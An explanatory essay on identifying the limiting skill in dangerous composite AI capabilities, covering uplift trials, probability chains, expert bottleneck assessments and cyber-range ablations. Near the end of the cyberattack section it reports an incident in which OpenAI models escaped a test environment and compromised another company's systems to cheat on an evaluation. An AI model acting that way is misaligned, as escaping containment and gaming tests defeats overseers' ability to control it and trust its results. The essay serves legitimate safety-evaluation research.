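# Finding the limiting skill inside a composite dangerous capability

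## What a composite capability is and how its steps combine

A composite capability is the ability to complete a whole task that needs several different skills. Restoring an old clock takes one, and so do dangerous tasks such as running a network intrusion from start to finish or carrying hazardous laboratory work through to a result. The companies that build the most advanced AI models, and the government institutes that test them, want to know whether a model has a dangerous composite capability or could give one to a person who lacks it. They can cheaply test a component skill, which is one of the skills that the task needs and that a tester can examine at least partly on its own. Testing end-to-end success, which means completing the whole task from its starting point to its goal, takes far more time and money. The two kinds of test often lead to different conclusions.

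Models have outperformed specialists on component skills for some time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, set a baseline by having people with PhDs or similar experience answer its open-ended questions, and they scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, the best models exceed the expert baseline by up to 60%. Models that anyone can download have since beaten experts too. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares thirteen of them on a 200-question molecular biology test with an expert reference score of 33%. All thirteen beat that score, and the weakest got 43.2%. The company adds that such scores do not establish whether a model can complete a laboratory workflow.

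A model's high scores do not guarantee that people who consult it will perform well. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios and asked which conditions might explain the symptoms and what the patient should do. Three large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the scenarios directly. Participants who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group, who could use whatever they would normally use at home. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found no significant difference in how often novices with LLMs and novices with only the internet finished the core of a multi-step laboratory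 workflow (5.2% against 6.6%), although the LLM users tended to get further through the individual steps.

The models in both trials are well behind today's, so the percentages may have changed, but the puzzle would remain. A completion rate of 5.2% could result from bad advice from the model, good advice that novices did not know how to ask for, or good advice that they lacked the manual skill to carry out. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the laboratory trial's transcripts and notebooks and found that many failures that had looked like poor bench technique began at an earlier, computer-based step, where the models often gave wrong advice.

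### Three questions behind the word "bottleneck"

Both trials aimed to measure uplift, which is how much better people do with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. The control groups had the web, so a model that only tells people what they would have found by searching produces no uplift, however accurate it is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that AI safety researchers mostly use the word for gains in ability that could create or amplify a risk, while human performance researchers use it for any measurable gain.

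Whether a given amount of uplift is alarming depends on a threat model, a description of who might cause a harm, by what route, and what they would need. Developers turn threat models into policy by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that they name in advance in their safety policies and that trigger safeguards or other action once a model reaches them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of testing practice from an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of being able to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy a weapon of mass destruction. Most of the available scores measure only parts of a whole task like this one.

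A bottleneck is the component whose improvement would most raise end-to-end success for a given actor with given resources. In practice, people use the word when answering three separate questions, and the answers can differ.

Sometimes the question is which step the model fails when it works alone. In a harmless example from drug discovery and genomics, *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents (models that act through tools over many steps) the records from 20 real laboratory decisions and asked each agent to commit to the next experiment. The best agent met 40.8% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted the earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. The weak component was therefore judgement about what to do next, which a test of biological knowledge would have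 missed.

The step a person most needs help with depends on what the person can already do. Even a mediocre model may help a great deal with a step the user is very bad at, and a superb one may add little where the user would have managed anyway. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to LLMs raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%, a much clearer gain than anyone saw in laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, calls the evidence mixed and suggests that the size of the effect may depend on the user's initial expertise. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that a trial with human participants measures the model's best ability together with the participants' ability to draw on it. Such a trial therefore cannot isolate the model's contribution.

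Governments care most about what limits harm in the world, and that limiting factor may not appear in any test. The Frontier Model Forum notes that benchmarks do not account for restrictions on hazardous materials and specialised facilities. Even a realistic trial removes some obstacles, because the organisers supply a goal, a workplace and materials, none of which a malicious actor could take for granted. When a test report says that "the bottleneck is hands-on skill", readers therefore need to know whether it means the bottleneck in the test or in the world. Hands-on skill could be what the novices lacked and still have little to do with why such harms are rare.

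### Multiplying the steps

Suppose that a person with no experience wants to get an old wall clock running again with a chatbot's help. The job has three steps: find the fault, obtain the right part, and fit it so that the clock keeps time. Our repairer finds the fault in nine clocks out of ten. Where that has gone well, the right part turns up eight times in ten. Of the clocks that get this far, only one in ten ends up running properly. The success rate for the whole job is the product of the step rates:

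$$P(\text{whole task}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Each $p_i$ is the chance of succeeding at step $i$ given that every earlier step succeeded. For the clock, the chance that every step succeeds is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.072, or about 7%.

We can infer very little about the repairer from the figure 0.072 alone. Three steps that each have a success rate of about 0.416 give the same product, and perfecting any one of them would raise the total to only about 0.17. A long task can also have a low score without any bad step. Twenty steps at 0.95 each give about 0.36, and perfecting one of them raises that by only about 5%, to 0.38. Looking for a single bottleneck assumes that the step rates are uneven, and that assumption needs to be checked.

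In the clock example, the gains from improving each step are very uneven. Making a step certain to succeed divides the total success rate by that step's present rate, which is the largest gain possible from improving that step alone. Perfect fault-finding would raise the total from 0.072 to 0.08 (a factor of 1.11), a perfect supply of parts would raise it to 0.09 (a factor of 1.25), and perfect fitting would raise it to 0.72 (a factor of 10). Small improvements follow the same order. Adding five percentage points to the fitting step raises the total by half, to 0.108, while adding five to the parts step raises it by about 6%.

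These multipliers are upper limits, but a bottleneck is defined by the improvement available to a given actor with given resources. Suppose the best available help would raise the success rate for fitting only from 0.1 to 0.12, because text can't steady a shaking hand, while a better catalogue would raise the rate for obtaining parts from 0.8 to 1. The catalogue would then improve the overall success rate slightly more (by a factor of 1.25, against 1.2), even though fitting would still have the lowest rate. The step with the lowest rate is the most useful one to improve only if its rate can be raised enough.

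The limiting step can also change quickly. If fitting rises to 0.5, the total rises to 0.36 and the three ceilings become 1.11, 1.25 and 2. Fitting still has the most room to improve, but by a much smaller margin. If fitting reaches 0.9, the supply of parts becomes the limiting step, even though it has not changed. The component skills of AI models can all change within months, so a finding about the limiting step applies to particular models and particular users at a particular date.

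The medical study measured the chain in the middle as well as at the end. Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. In conversation with participants, the three models mentioned one in 65.7%, 67.0% and 73.2% of cases. The participants' final answers contained one in fewer than 34.5%. So a bit more than a quarter of the models' performance was lost before a relevant condition came up in the conversation, and at least half of the rest was lost between the conversation and the final answer. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely to see why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and only 7 of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later. Participants also had trouble picking the right suggestion out of several. About 34% of the conditions the models mentioned were correct, compared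 with about 39% of those participants wrote down. More medical knowledge in the model would not have helped with either problem.

### The O-ring theory

Economists had a theory of such chains decades before anyone tested chatbots. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the name from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the cold made one kind of them, the O-rings, malfunction. Kremer writes the expected output of a firm as

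$$E(y) = k^{\alpha}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right) n B$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks, $k$ is capital, the exponent $\alpha$ sets how strongly capital counts, and $B$ is output per worker with one unit of capital when everybody performs perfectly. The important part is the product in the middle. Each $q_i$ is a worker's skill, which Kremer defines as the share of the product's maximum value that one can expect to survive that worker's handling of the task. A $q$ of 0.95 may describe somebody who ruins one item in twenty, or somebody who takes 5% off the value of every item.

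Kremer's theory assumes that workers make mistakes independently and that, within a single chain, quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot substitute for one good one. Skill at one task is therefore worth more when the people doing the other tasks are good. Kremer uses this to explain why highly skilled workers cluster in the same firms, and why modest differences in skill between countries could produce enormous differences in income. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a later paper on economic development, relies on a related mechanism, in which a problem at any point in a production chain can greatly reduce output if the inputs are complements.

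The same arithmetic affects how to interpret progress in AI. Raising the fitting step from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 0.288 to the clock repairer's overall success rate when the earlier rates are 0.9 and 0.8. For a clumsier repairer with 0.3 at both earlier steps, the same improvement adds only 0.036. An evaluator who tested only the clumsier repairer would conclude that help with fitting hardly matters. Small improvements across many steps also compound. Ten steps at 0.8 give an overall rate of 0.11, and ten steps at 0.9 give 0.35, so an end-to-end score can triple even though no step improved by more than 0.1. Conversely, component skills may improve a good deal while the end-to-end score stays near zero.

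Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this reasoning to AI agents. METR had tested agents on 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, reasoning and machine learning, and found that they succeeded less often on longer tasks. Ord showed that a constant chance of failure for each minute of human working time fits this decline about as well as METR's own curve. If that is right, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that success on these tasks requires success at every subtask, and that the agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

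Later work casts doubt on the constant failure rate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes a later statement by Ord that the rate probably declines as a task goes on, but argues that the data do not support this either. If each task has its own constant failure rate, and some rates are higher than others, the average rate still declines over time because the harder tasks tend to fail early, leaving mostly easier ones. This undermines shortcuts for estimating the probabilities, but multiplying them remains valid because that is just the rule for combining conditional probabilities.

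### What breaks the simple picture

The clock repairer had one try at each step, one way of doing the job and nobody to ask for help. Relaxing any of these conditions can change the overall chance of success a lot, and can change which step limits it.

Retries come first because they can raise the chance of success so much. Ten independent tries at a step with a success rate of 0.1 succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. Ten tries at fitting therefore raise the repairer's total from 0.072 to about 0.47, without any gain in skill. Kremer ruled this out by assuming that quantity cannot replace quality. Retrying requires some way of noticing the failure, and the failed attempt must not use up anything irreplaceable. In Kremer's sequential version of the theory, a late mistake destroys more than an early one because it wastes everything already put in.

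That calculation also depends on the tries being independent. Suppose that half of all clocks can be repaired, with a one-in-five chance of success on each try, and the other half are worn out beyond repair. The average success rate for a single try is still 0.1, but ten tries now succeed in about 45% of cases. If one clock in ten is always repaired on the first try and the rest never are, ten tries are no better than one. AI agents seem to lie between independence and this extreme. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's repeated runs in which 83% of the sets were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% that independence predicts. Repeating an agent's attempt therefore raises the chance of success by less than the formula for independent tries suggests.

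Failures at different steps can also be linked, which matters when a tester measures components separately and multiplies the results. The formula requires each rate to be conditional on success at the earlier steps, but separate tests give unconditional rates. If those rates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, multiplying them gives 0.072, which assumes that the steps are independent. If they are linked, the true total can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.1, depending on whether the few clocks the repairer can fit parts to are also clocks with findable faults and obtainable parts. The total cannot exceed 0.1 because a chain cannot succeed more often than its worst step, provided that the tests cover the same cases and conditions as the real task.

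There is evidence that models do worse at a step when it is part of a longer task. In four preregistered experiments on two open reasoning models, Zhao gave a model the same problem at two lengths and scored only the opening steps that both versions shared. Asking for twice as many steps lowered average accuracy on those shared steps every time. The longer lists the model had to consult accounted for the largest part of the drop. The exercises were synthetic, so it is unclear how far the effect carries over to realistic work. Where it does, a component score from a short, clean test overstates how well the model will do at that component in the middle of a long task.

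Alternative routes cause a different sort of error. Instead of fitting the old part, the repairer could install a complete modern mechanism, which succeeds, say, four times in ten. With the other rates unchanged, the success rate for the whole repair becomes 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288. If the repairer takes this easier route, raising the success rate for fitting the old part from 0.1 to 0.3 makes no difference. A step limits the whole task only if every workable route passes through it, and any list of routes may be incomplete because it depends on what people have imagined and researched.

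Finally, someone else may supply the step. A repairer who knows a clockmaker with a 95% success rate at fitting has an overall success rate of about 68%, and the supply of parts becomes the limiting step. Only the repairer's circumstances have changed, not the task or the chatbot, which is why the definition of a bottleneck mentions an actor and resources. Other AI models can also supply the step. The Frontier Model Forum warns that testing one model at a time may miss what several can do together. If one model succeeds at a task's two steps 90% and 20% of the time, and another succeeds 20% and 90% of the time, each completes the task 18% of the time. A user who gives each step to the better model succeeds 81% of the time.

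### Three kinds of assessment

AI developers have settled on a few ways of getting evidence about chains like these, which the Frontier Model Forum sorts into three kinds. Each kind takes more time and money than the one before, and developers often move from one to the next as a model gets closer to a capability threshold.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model's scores with those of a model the developer has already evaluated. If the new model consistently scores lower than one already judged safe to release, the developer can infer that its risk is acceptable without identifying which step limits the composite capability.

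A bottleneck assessment tests a model for specific skills that domain experts believe would remove an obstacle to severe harm. If the model lacks such a skill, the developer concludes that the obstacle would remain even if the model were widely available. The reliability of this conclusion depends on how well the experts chose the obstacle.

A threat simulation assessment runs a substantial part of the scenario from start to finish, replacing anything dangerous with safe substitutes. Trials with people compare those who have the model with those who do not. Testers do not need to pick the right bottleneck beforehand, but the overall result does not identify the limiting step unless they also record what happens during the run.

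## Choosing the limiting step by expert judgement and threat modelling

Before running a bottleneck assessment, evaluators have to decide which step to test. They rarely have success-rate data for every step of a dangerous task, so they rely on records of past incidents and on people who know the field.

### From a named barrier to a verdict

In the procedure the Frontier Model Forum describes, experts first look at historical cases and identify a barrier, such as knowledge or a practical skill, that has kept people from causing severe harm. The barrier depends on the route to harm. The Forum points out that helping someone build a weapon and helping someone steal one require different tests.

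Evaluators then build a proxy test, a safe task that draws on the same skill. For specialist knowledge, this could be a set of troubleshooting questions. The test is useful only if it shows the full extent of the model's ability, so developers work on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and computing power used to bring out what a model can do. Many test a version that they have trained to refuse less, because ordinary refusals would hide abilities that a determined user could reach. How much elicitation is needed depends on the threat model, because a well-funded group might remove the safety training altogether, while a novice would probably rely on tricks that others have published.

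Evaluators also measure how people do on the same test, because a model's score is hard to interpret without a human baseline. Small choices can change that baseline a lot, including whether participants may look things up, how much time they have, how much they are paid for doing well and how expert they are. For example, a model looks stronger against experts working from memory than against experts with a search engine.

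Finally, the evaluators judge whether the barrier still holds. If a novice using the model performs far below expert level, they can take this as evidence that the barrier holds. If the model overcomes every barrier they can identify, the developer may add safeguards as a precaution or go on to a threat simulation. The Forum states that using experts as the yardstick assumes risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level. That assumption is weakest where people can retry easily, because persistence can then make up for a lack of skill.

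A barrier that still stands limits the whole task if every workable route runs into it, whereas finding that a barrier has gone shows only that one step is now easier. Developers therefore depend most on the experts' choice of barrier when the result is reassuring.

### Pricing the steps of a cyberattack

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, gives a detailed example of how to choose the limiting step. It starts from the effort an attack takes. Many sophisticated attacks are already possible but take a lot of expert time, and the paper argues that the main danger from advanced AI in this field is that it could make the laborious steps quick and easy. The framework has four stages.

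The first is to collect a "basket" of typical attacks, like the basket of goods used to measure inflation. The team analysed over 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and a large set of incident reports, and settled on seven archetypes, including phishing, malware and denial-of-service attacks. They favoured attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. The last criterion makes the sample depend on a guess about AI made before any model was tested. The records also probably cover some attackers better than others. One source was the activity of known hacking groups on Google's Gemini models, which is a good guide to what skilled attackers try but offers little evidence of where novices get stuck.

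The second stage is to find the bottlenecks. The team used a standard model of intrusions with seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective, and drew a first list of candidates from incident data. Ten offensive security experts at Google then studied thirteen high-impact attacks from 2010 onwards, two attacks each. They estimated how many working days and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each phase of the attack without AI. The team converted the days into dollars and called any phase that made up at least 10% of the total cost a bottleneck.

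By this measure, preparing the means of attack was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen cases and accounted for about 36% of the cost on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and accounted for about 19%. Some of the averages depend heavily on individual cases. Leaving out the SolarWinds espionage operation cuts the average cost of the final phase from $525,000 to $16,500.

A step that takes a long time does not necessarily limit success. Suppose the clock repairer spends six hours finding the fault, three and a half hours obtaining the part and half an hour fitting it. Fitting fails nine times in ten, but it takes only 5% of the time, so it would not count as a bottleneck under the 10% rule. If the repairer can keep trying until the clock runs, fitting will take ten tries on average, or five hours, and its share of the time will rise to 34%. A time estimate can therefore identify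 an unreliable step when the person can try again. It misses an unreliable step that allows only one try, and there is no sensible estimate for a step the person cannot do at all.

It matters whose effort the experts were estimating. A phase that takes a Google security expert two days may be the one that a beginner never gets through. The estimates are therefore a better guide to how much effort AI could save people who can already carry out attacks than to who might newly become able to.

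In the third stage, evaluators design tests of how much easier a model makes each bottleneck to overcome. They can measure how long the model takes compared with a person, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs and whether it can repeat the task against many targets. In the fourth stage, they run the tests and combine the results into a "cost differential score" for the model.

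The team obtained 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs, a company that designs security evaluations. In each, the model had up to 30 commands to find a hidden piece of text. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50: both of the simplest, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It succeeded on 40% of the challenges about staying undetected and about 6% of those about exploiting vulnerabilities. The team suggests that the challenges about staying undetected may have been easier because they required fewer long sequences of exact syntax. If so, part of the gap between the two skills came from a general weakness at typing commands correctly, and that part would close once models improved at typing them.

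Those scores are now out of date. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. The later tests allowed between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, so some of the rise since Gemini 2.0 Flash may come from more lenient testing.

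According to the 2025 report, the company estimated savings by asking one or two experts per case to estimate the cost of each phase, then estimating how much of that phase AI could foreseeably automate. If a chatbot could take over half of the fault-finding in the ten-hour clock repair, it would save three hours, or 30%. The hard part is connecting such an estimate to a test score. Solving 11 of 12 challenges does not correspond to any particular reduction in the cost of an attack, so experts have to judge what the score implies.

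Gemini 3 Pro's other result in the same report shows how much can be missing from a list of bottlenecks. The model passed nearly all of the 12 hard challenges, each of which tests a single presumed bottleneck. In preliminary tests, it solved none of Google DeepMind's 13 new challenges, which simulate whole attacks with several stages, from start to finish. These totals could mean that the limiting skill was linking the stages together, which the single-task tests barely touch, or that the individual stages were harder in the new simulations.

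Models have improved since then. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an incident disclosed in July 2026 in which OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and compromised another AI company's systems to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. Those models evidently had little difficulty linking stages together.

### What makes a capability critical

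Cost is only one reason for singling out a skill. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) calls a capability critical if it is a bottleneck for the people who might cause harm, addresses the most challenging part of the work, or allows them to operate on a much larger scale. Gekker, Segal and colleagues work at Pattern Labs, so the paper's advice and the Google DeepMind challenges come partly from the same source.

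The three grounds can pick out different skills. The hardest part of a job may not hold anyone back if they can buy it ready-made, as the clock repairer could by installing a modern mechanism. A skill that allows scaling may not be a barrier to a single attempt. A machine that mends a thousand clocks a week gives no new ability to somebody who can already mend one, but it leaves them with many more working clocks. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues judged that the AI models of their time mainly added speed and scale to attacks, and someone searching for missing skills could easily overlook that kind of help.

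Gekker and colleagues first ask what decision the test will inform, then who might do what to whom, and only then which capabilities would make a critical difference. In their worked example, an official has to decide whether to allow the release of an AI system and is worried about software developers who attack the critical infrastructure they work for. General programming and reconnaissance from outside are not critical capabilities here, because these developers can already program and already know the target. Reconnaissance was one of the two most common bottlenecks in the Google DeepMind survey, but the two findings are compatible because outsiders have to gather the information about the target that insiders already have.

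The last step is to set a threshold for the chosen capability. Gekker and colleagues want thresholds that are reasonably easy to measure, correspond closely to the threat, and leave experts little room to disagree about whether a model has crossed them. They would much rather have those disagreements while designing the test than after seeing the result, when a release may depend on that result.

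CSIS similarly asks evaluators to name the harmful outcome, the actor, what that actor already has, the bottleneck that the model weakens and the obstacles that remain. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) finds that most companies' policies concentrate on how models lower the barriers for people with little skill, and generally don't address how highly skilled, well-resourced groups might use them. Those groups may gain less from AI but could do the most harm, and their bottlenecks may be very different from those listed for novices.

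### Turning up one thing at a time

The phrase "bottleneck analysis" also has a quite different use. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) borrows methods developed for nuclear power and spaceflight, where engineers estimate the likelihood and severity of accidents by tracing the sequences of events that could lead to them. It divides the features of an AI system and its surroundings into "aspects", which include the system's abilities, specialist knowledge and access to tools, and the parts of society it could affect.

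An assessor takes one aspect, imagines it at the highest level plausible for the system, holds everything else fixed and asks what new harms become possible. The assessor repeats this for every aspect, assuming for the sake of the exercise that each in turn is the bottleneck. The Google DeepMind team instead uses "bottleneck" for something it has found. Wisakanto and colleagues want to discover harms that nobody has listed yet, while a bottleneck assessment starts with a known harm and looks for what is preventing it.

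This method can identify dangers outside the model. One of the paper's examples is society's ability to tell what is true. If that ability weakens, an AI system could do more damage without having improved, and tests of the model's skills would not detect the change.

Assessing changes one at a time can badly underestimate their combined effect when they arrive together, as they may when a new model is better at everything. If each step of a two-step job succeeds 10% of the time, the whole job succeeds 1% of the time. Perfecting either step alone raises the total to 10%, but perfecting both raises it to 100%. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore add a separate analysis of how aspects interact.

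*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes calculating the bottleneck with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked events with probabilities attached. The user varies the probability of one starting condition at a time and sees which change moves the final risk most. This is close to the definition of a bottleneck as the component whose improvement matters most. The network can also show the effect of several changes at once. But the accuracy of the ranking depends on the probabilities and links that people put in.

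In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) model cyber risk by multiplying the success rates of an attack's phases. They say they chose all the parameter values themselves, as illustrations. The model also assumes that each phase's success rate is the same for attackers of every skill level. This simplifies the calculation, but the model cannot represent a step that stops a novice but barely slows an expert. For biology, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support a numerical threshold.

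### Where the choice goes wrong

The most obvious danger is that the experts name the wrong barrier. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of thinking up new biological threats, which it describes as an agreed bottleneck. A model could fail a test of that skill and still help in ways that nobody tested. Experts can also overrate a barrier. In the laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, cell culture proved easier than experts had predicted. A model's failure to help with such a step is not reassuring, because people did not need the help.

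Threat simulations offer a partial check because evaluators can compare scores on bottleneck tests with success in a more realistic setting. Gemini 3 Pro's results suggest that passing the single-task tests was too weak a sign of end-to-end ability, which is the safer kind of error for a proxy. The dangerous error would be a model failing the bottleneck test but completing the simulation, and a developer that runs simulations only on models that have passed the bottleneck tests cannot detect it.

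Even a well-chosen test goes out of date. The Forum warns that a model that fails a test with today's tools may pass it, unchanged, with later ones. Some developers leave a margin for this or treat a result as valid for a limited time. A margin is easier to justify when the model stays behind the developer's own interface, because the developer can test it again and add safeguards. A developer can still retest a model after people have downloaded it, but can't withdraw their copies.

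Testing models separately also misses the risk of combining them, because a person can give each step to whichever model does it better. If two models each fail a different bottleneck test, both developers can report that a barrier remains, yet somebody who uses both models may face neither barrier. To rule this out, a developer would have to ask which barriers remain for somebody who already has every other available model, and the answer can change whenever a competitor releases a new one.

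This would be less worrying if experts reliably agreed on where the barriers are, but there is little published evidence on whether they do. In the Google DeepMind survey, two experts made independent estimates for seven of the thirteen cases. For the other six, a second expert only commented on the first one's figures. The paper does not report how far apart the paired estimates were.

The closest evidence comes from studies of related questions. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) asked experts how much AI would change certain risk factors in cyberattacks if a model could solve given benchmark tasks. It used a Delphi process, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and may revise their own. Some of the answers look like mistakes. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently having ignored it, and another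 gave identical estimates for every benchmark task linked to a risk factor, however hard the task. Such mistakes would mostly average out in a large panel, but with only one or two experts per case, as at Google DeepMind, a single mistake could determine which phase is treated as the bottleneck.

Experts also differ about which dangers deserve attention. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, asked them to pick the three that worried them most from 24 areas of AI risk. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 26.8%, compared with the 12.5% each area would have got if experts had picked at random. People who disagree about priorities may still agree about the steps of a particular attack, so this is only indirect evidence about bottlenecks. But it suggests that a different panel might have chosen different scenarios to analyse,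 and the scenario largely determines which barriers experts name.

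## Isolating steps with task ablations and cyber ranges

Evaluators can check experts' judgments about which step limits a task by running a task ablation, in which they supply, remove or hold fixed one step and see how the overall result changes. If our clock repairer nearly always fails alone but usually succeeds when a clockmaker does the fitting, then fitting was the limiting step, even if the experts predicted otherwise. Cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing multi-step attacks, provide related evidence because testers can see how far each model gets before it stops.

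### What supplying a step reveals

The repairer mends about 7% of clocks alone, and would mend 72% with help from a clockmaker who never fails at fitting. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.1, the repairer's own success rate at fitting. The evaluator can therefore calculate the success rate for one step from two end-to-end results, without testing that step separately.

Smaller effects are hard to detect. Perfect help with fault-finding would raise the overall success rate only from 7.2% to 8%. In a batch of ten clocks, the repairer has a 47% chance of mending none without that help and a 43% chance with it, so ten tries in each condition are too few to distinguish the two. AISI often gives a model about ten attempts at a range, which is enough to reveal a step that blocks nearly every attempt but too few to rank the other steps.

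Supplying one step at a time can also mislead when two steps often fail. If the repairer also obtained the right part only 10% of the time, the overall success rate would be 0.9% alone and 9% with the clockmaker's help. Ten aided attempts would all fail about 39% of the time, and an evaluator who saw ten failures might wrongly conclude that fitting was not a limiting step. A better test would supply everything except the step in question. To test fitting, the evaluator would give the repairer the right part and a clock with a known fault, then see whether the repairer can fit the part.

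The drawback is that the repairer then works in unusually good conditions. The repairer's own first two steps would not have left a tidy bench with the right part on it, so the measured rate may be too high. Help with one step also tends to give away part of another, as when handing over a particular cog reveals which cog was broken.

Two projects from 2024 used weaker kinds of help. Cybench, a benchmark of puzzles from hacking competitions, broke each puzzle into smaller questions leading towards the answer. Cybench could then compare an agent given only the final goal with one guided by the questions. The questions showed the agent a route but left it to do the work, so a large gap between the two conditions would suggest that the agent had trouble finding the route.

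In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how much help an agent needed to finish tasks it could not complete alone. A human expert steered the agent by choosing among actions it proposed. This help can be measured in bits, and choosing one of eight suggestions conveys at most three bits. An agent that needs three bits to finish a task is much closer to working alone than one that needs ninety, though both fail without help. If most of the steering happens at one step, that step is a good candidate for the bottleneck.

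### Holding the coding fixed

AI research takes skill at writing and running code, as well as what researchers call taste, which includes choosing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Tests of whole research projects mix the two. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates them by giving everyone the same coder, which holds the whole coding component fixed.

The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, which is always Anthropic's Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results, and the Researcher then decides what to try next. The Researcher cannot see the code or run any itself, and nobody tells the Coder whether it is working for a person or a model. Two other models check the messages in each direction to keep both sides to their roles. The eight tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data, and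 each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on a single high-end chip.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked through the same Coder with the same computing budget. They scored each model by how much computing it needed to match the best human attempt at each task. A model that needs 20 hours to match a result that took the expert 40 has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

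Better coding can't explain Opus 5.5's lead, because the experts had the same Coder, but some of the lead could come from giving the Coder better instructions. The multiplier also depends on which Coder is used, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that a different one could change both the individual scores and the trend over time. For instance, a Coder that botched most experiments would hold back good and bad Researchers alike and might hide much of the difference between them.

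Splitting a job between two agents could itself make the work worse. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do the tasks alone, writing its own code. Its multiplier was 0.80 alone and 0.84 through the Coder, a ratio of 1.05. The interval around that ratio runs from 0.69 to 1.67, so splitting the job could still have a fairly large effect in either direction. The model also worked differently alone, doing about three times as many training runs but checking its score about half as often.

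Opus 4.8 was a good choice for this check because the Coder was also Opus 4.8, so coding skill was nearly the same in both conditions (the Coder used a slightly lower reasoning setting). The comparison therefore mostly measures how much the split lowers performance. For the same reason, it cannot show whether coding or taste limits AI research as a whole. That would take a similar comparison with a model that codes much worse or much better than the Coder.

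TasteVal also includes an ablation by removal. The Researcher can normally get a score for each attempt as it goes along, but on four tasks Jaffe and Sherburn removed the scores and did not explain how they would judge the final result. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057, though with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. Both models usually built their own tests, but Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its own training data and got poor predictions. Without the scores, a researcher has to work out how to measure progress, a step that the normal version of the tasks supplies.

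Even after this much separation, "taste" can be divided further. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check this variation. To find out what limits models at choosing experiments, an evaluator could supply that check and measure how much their choices improve.

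### Counting steps in The Last Ones

A network intrusion is harder to divide between two agents, because what an attacker learns at one point shapes what they try at the next. AISI has instead built the whole network and watched where models stop. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the institute began with puzzles from hacking competitions but found that they were too simple and unrealistic, and that they poorly represented the monitoring real defenders do. Such puzzles also test skills separately. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025.

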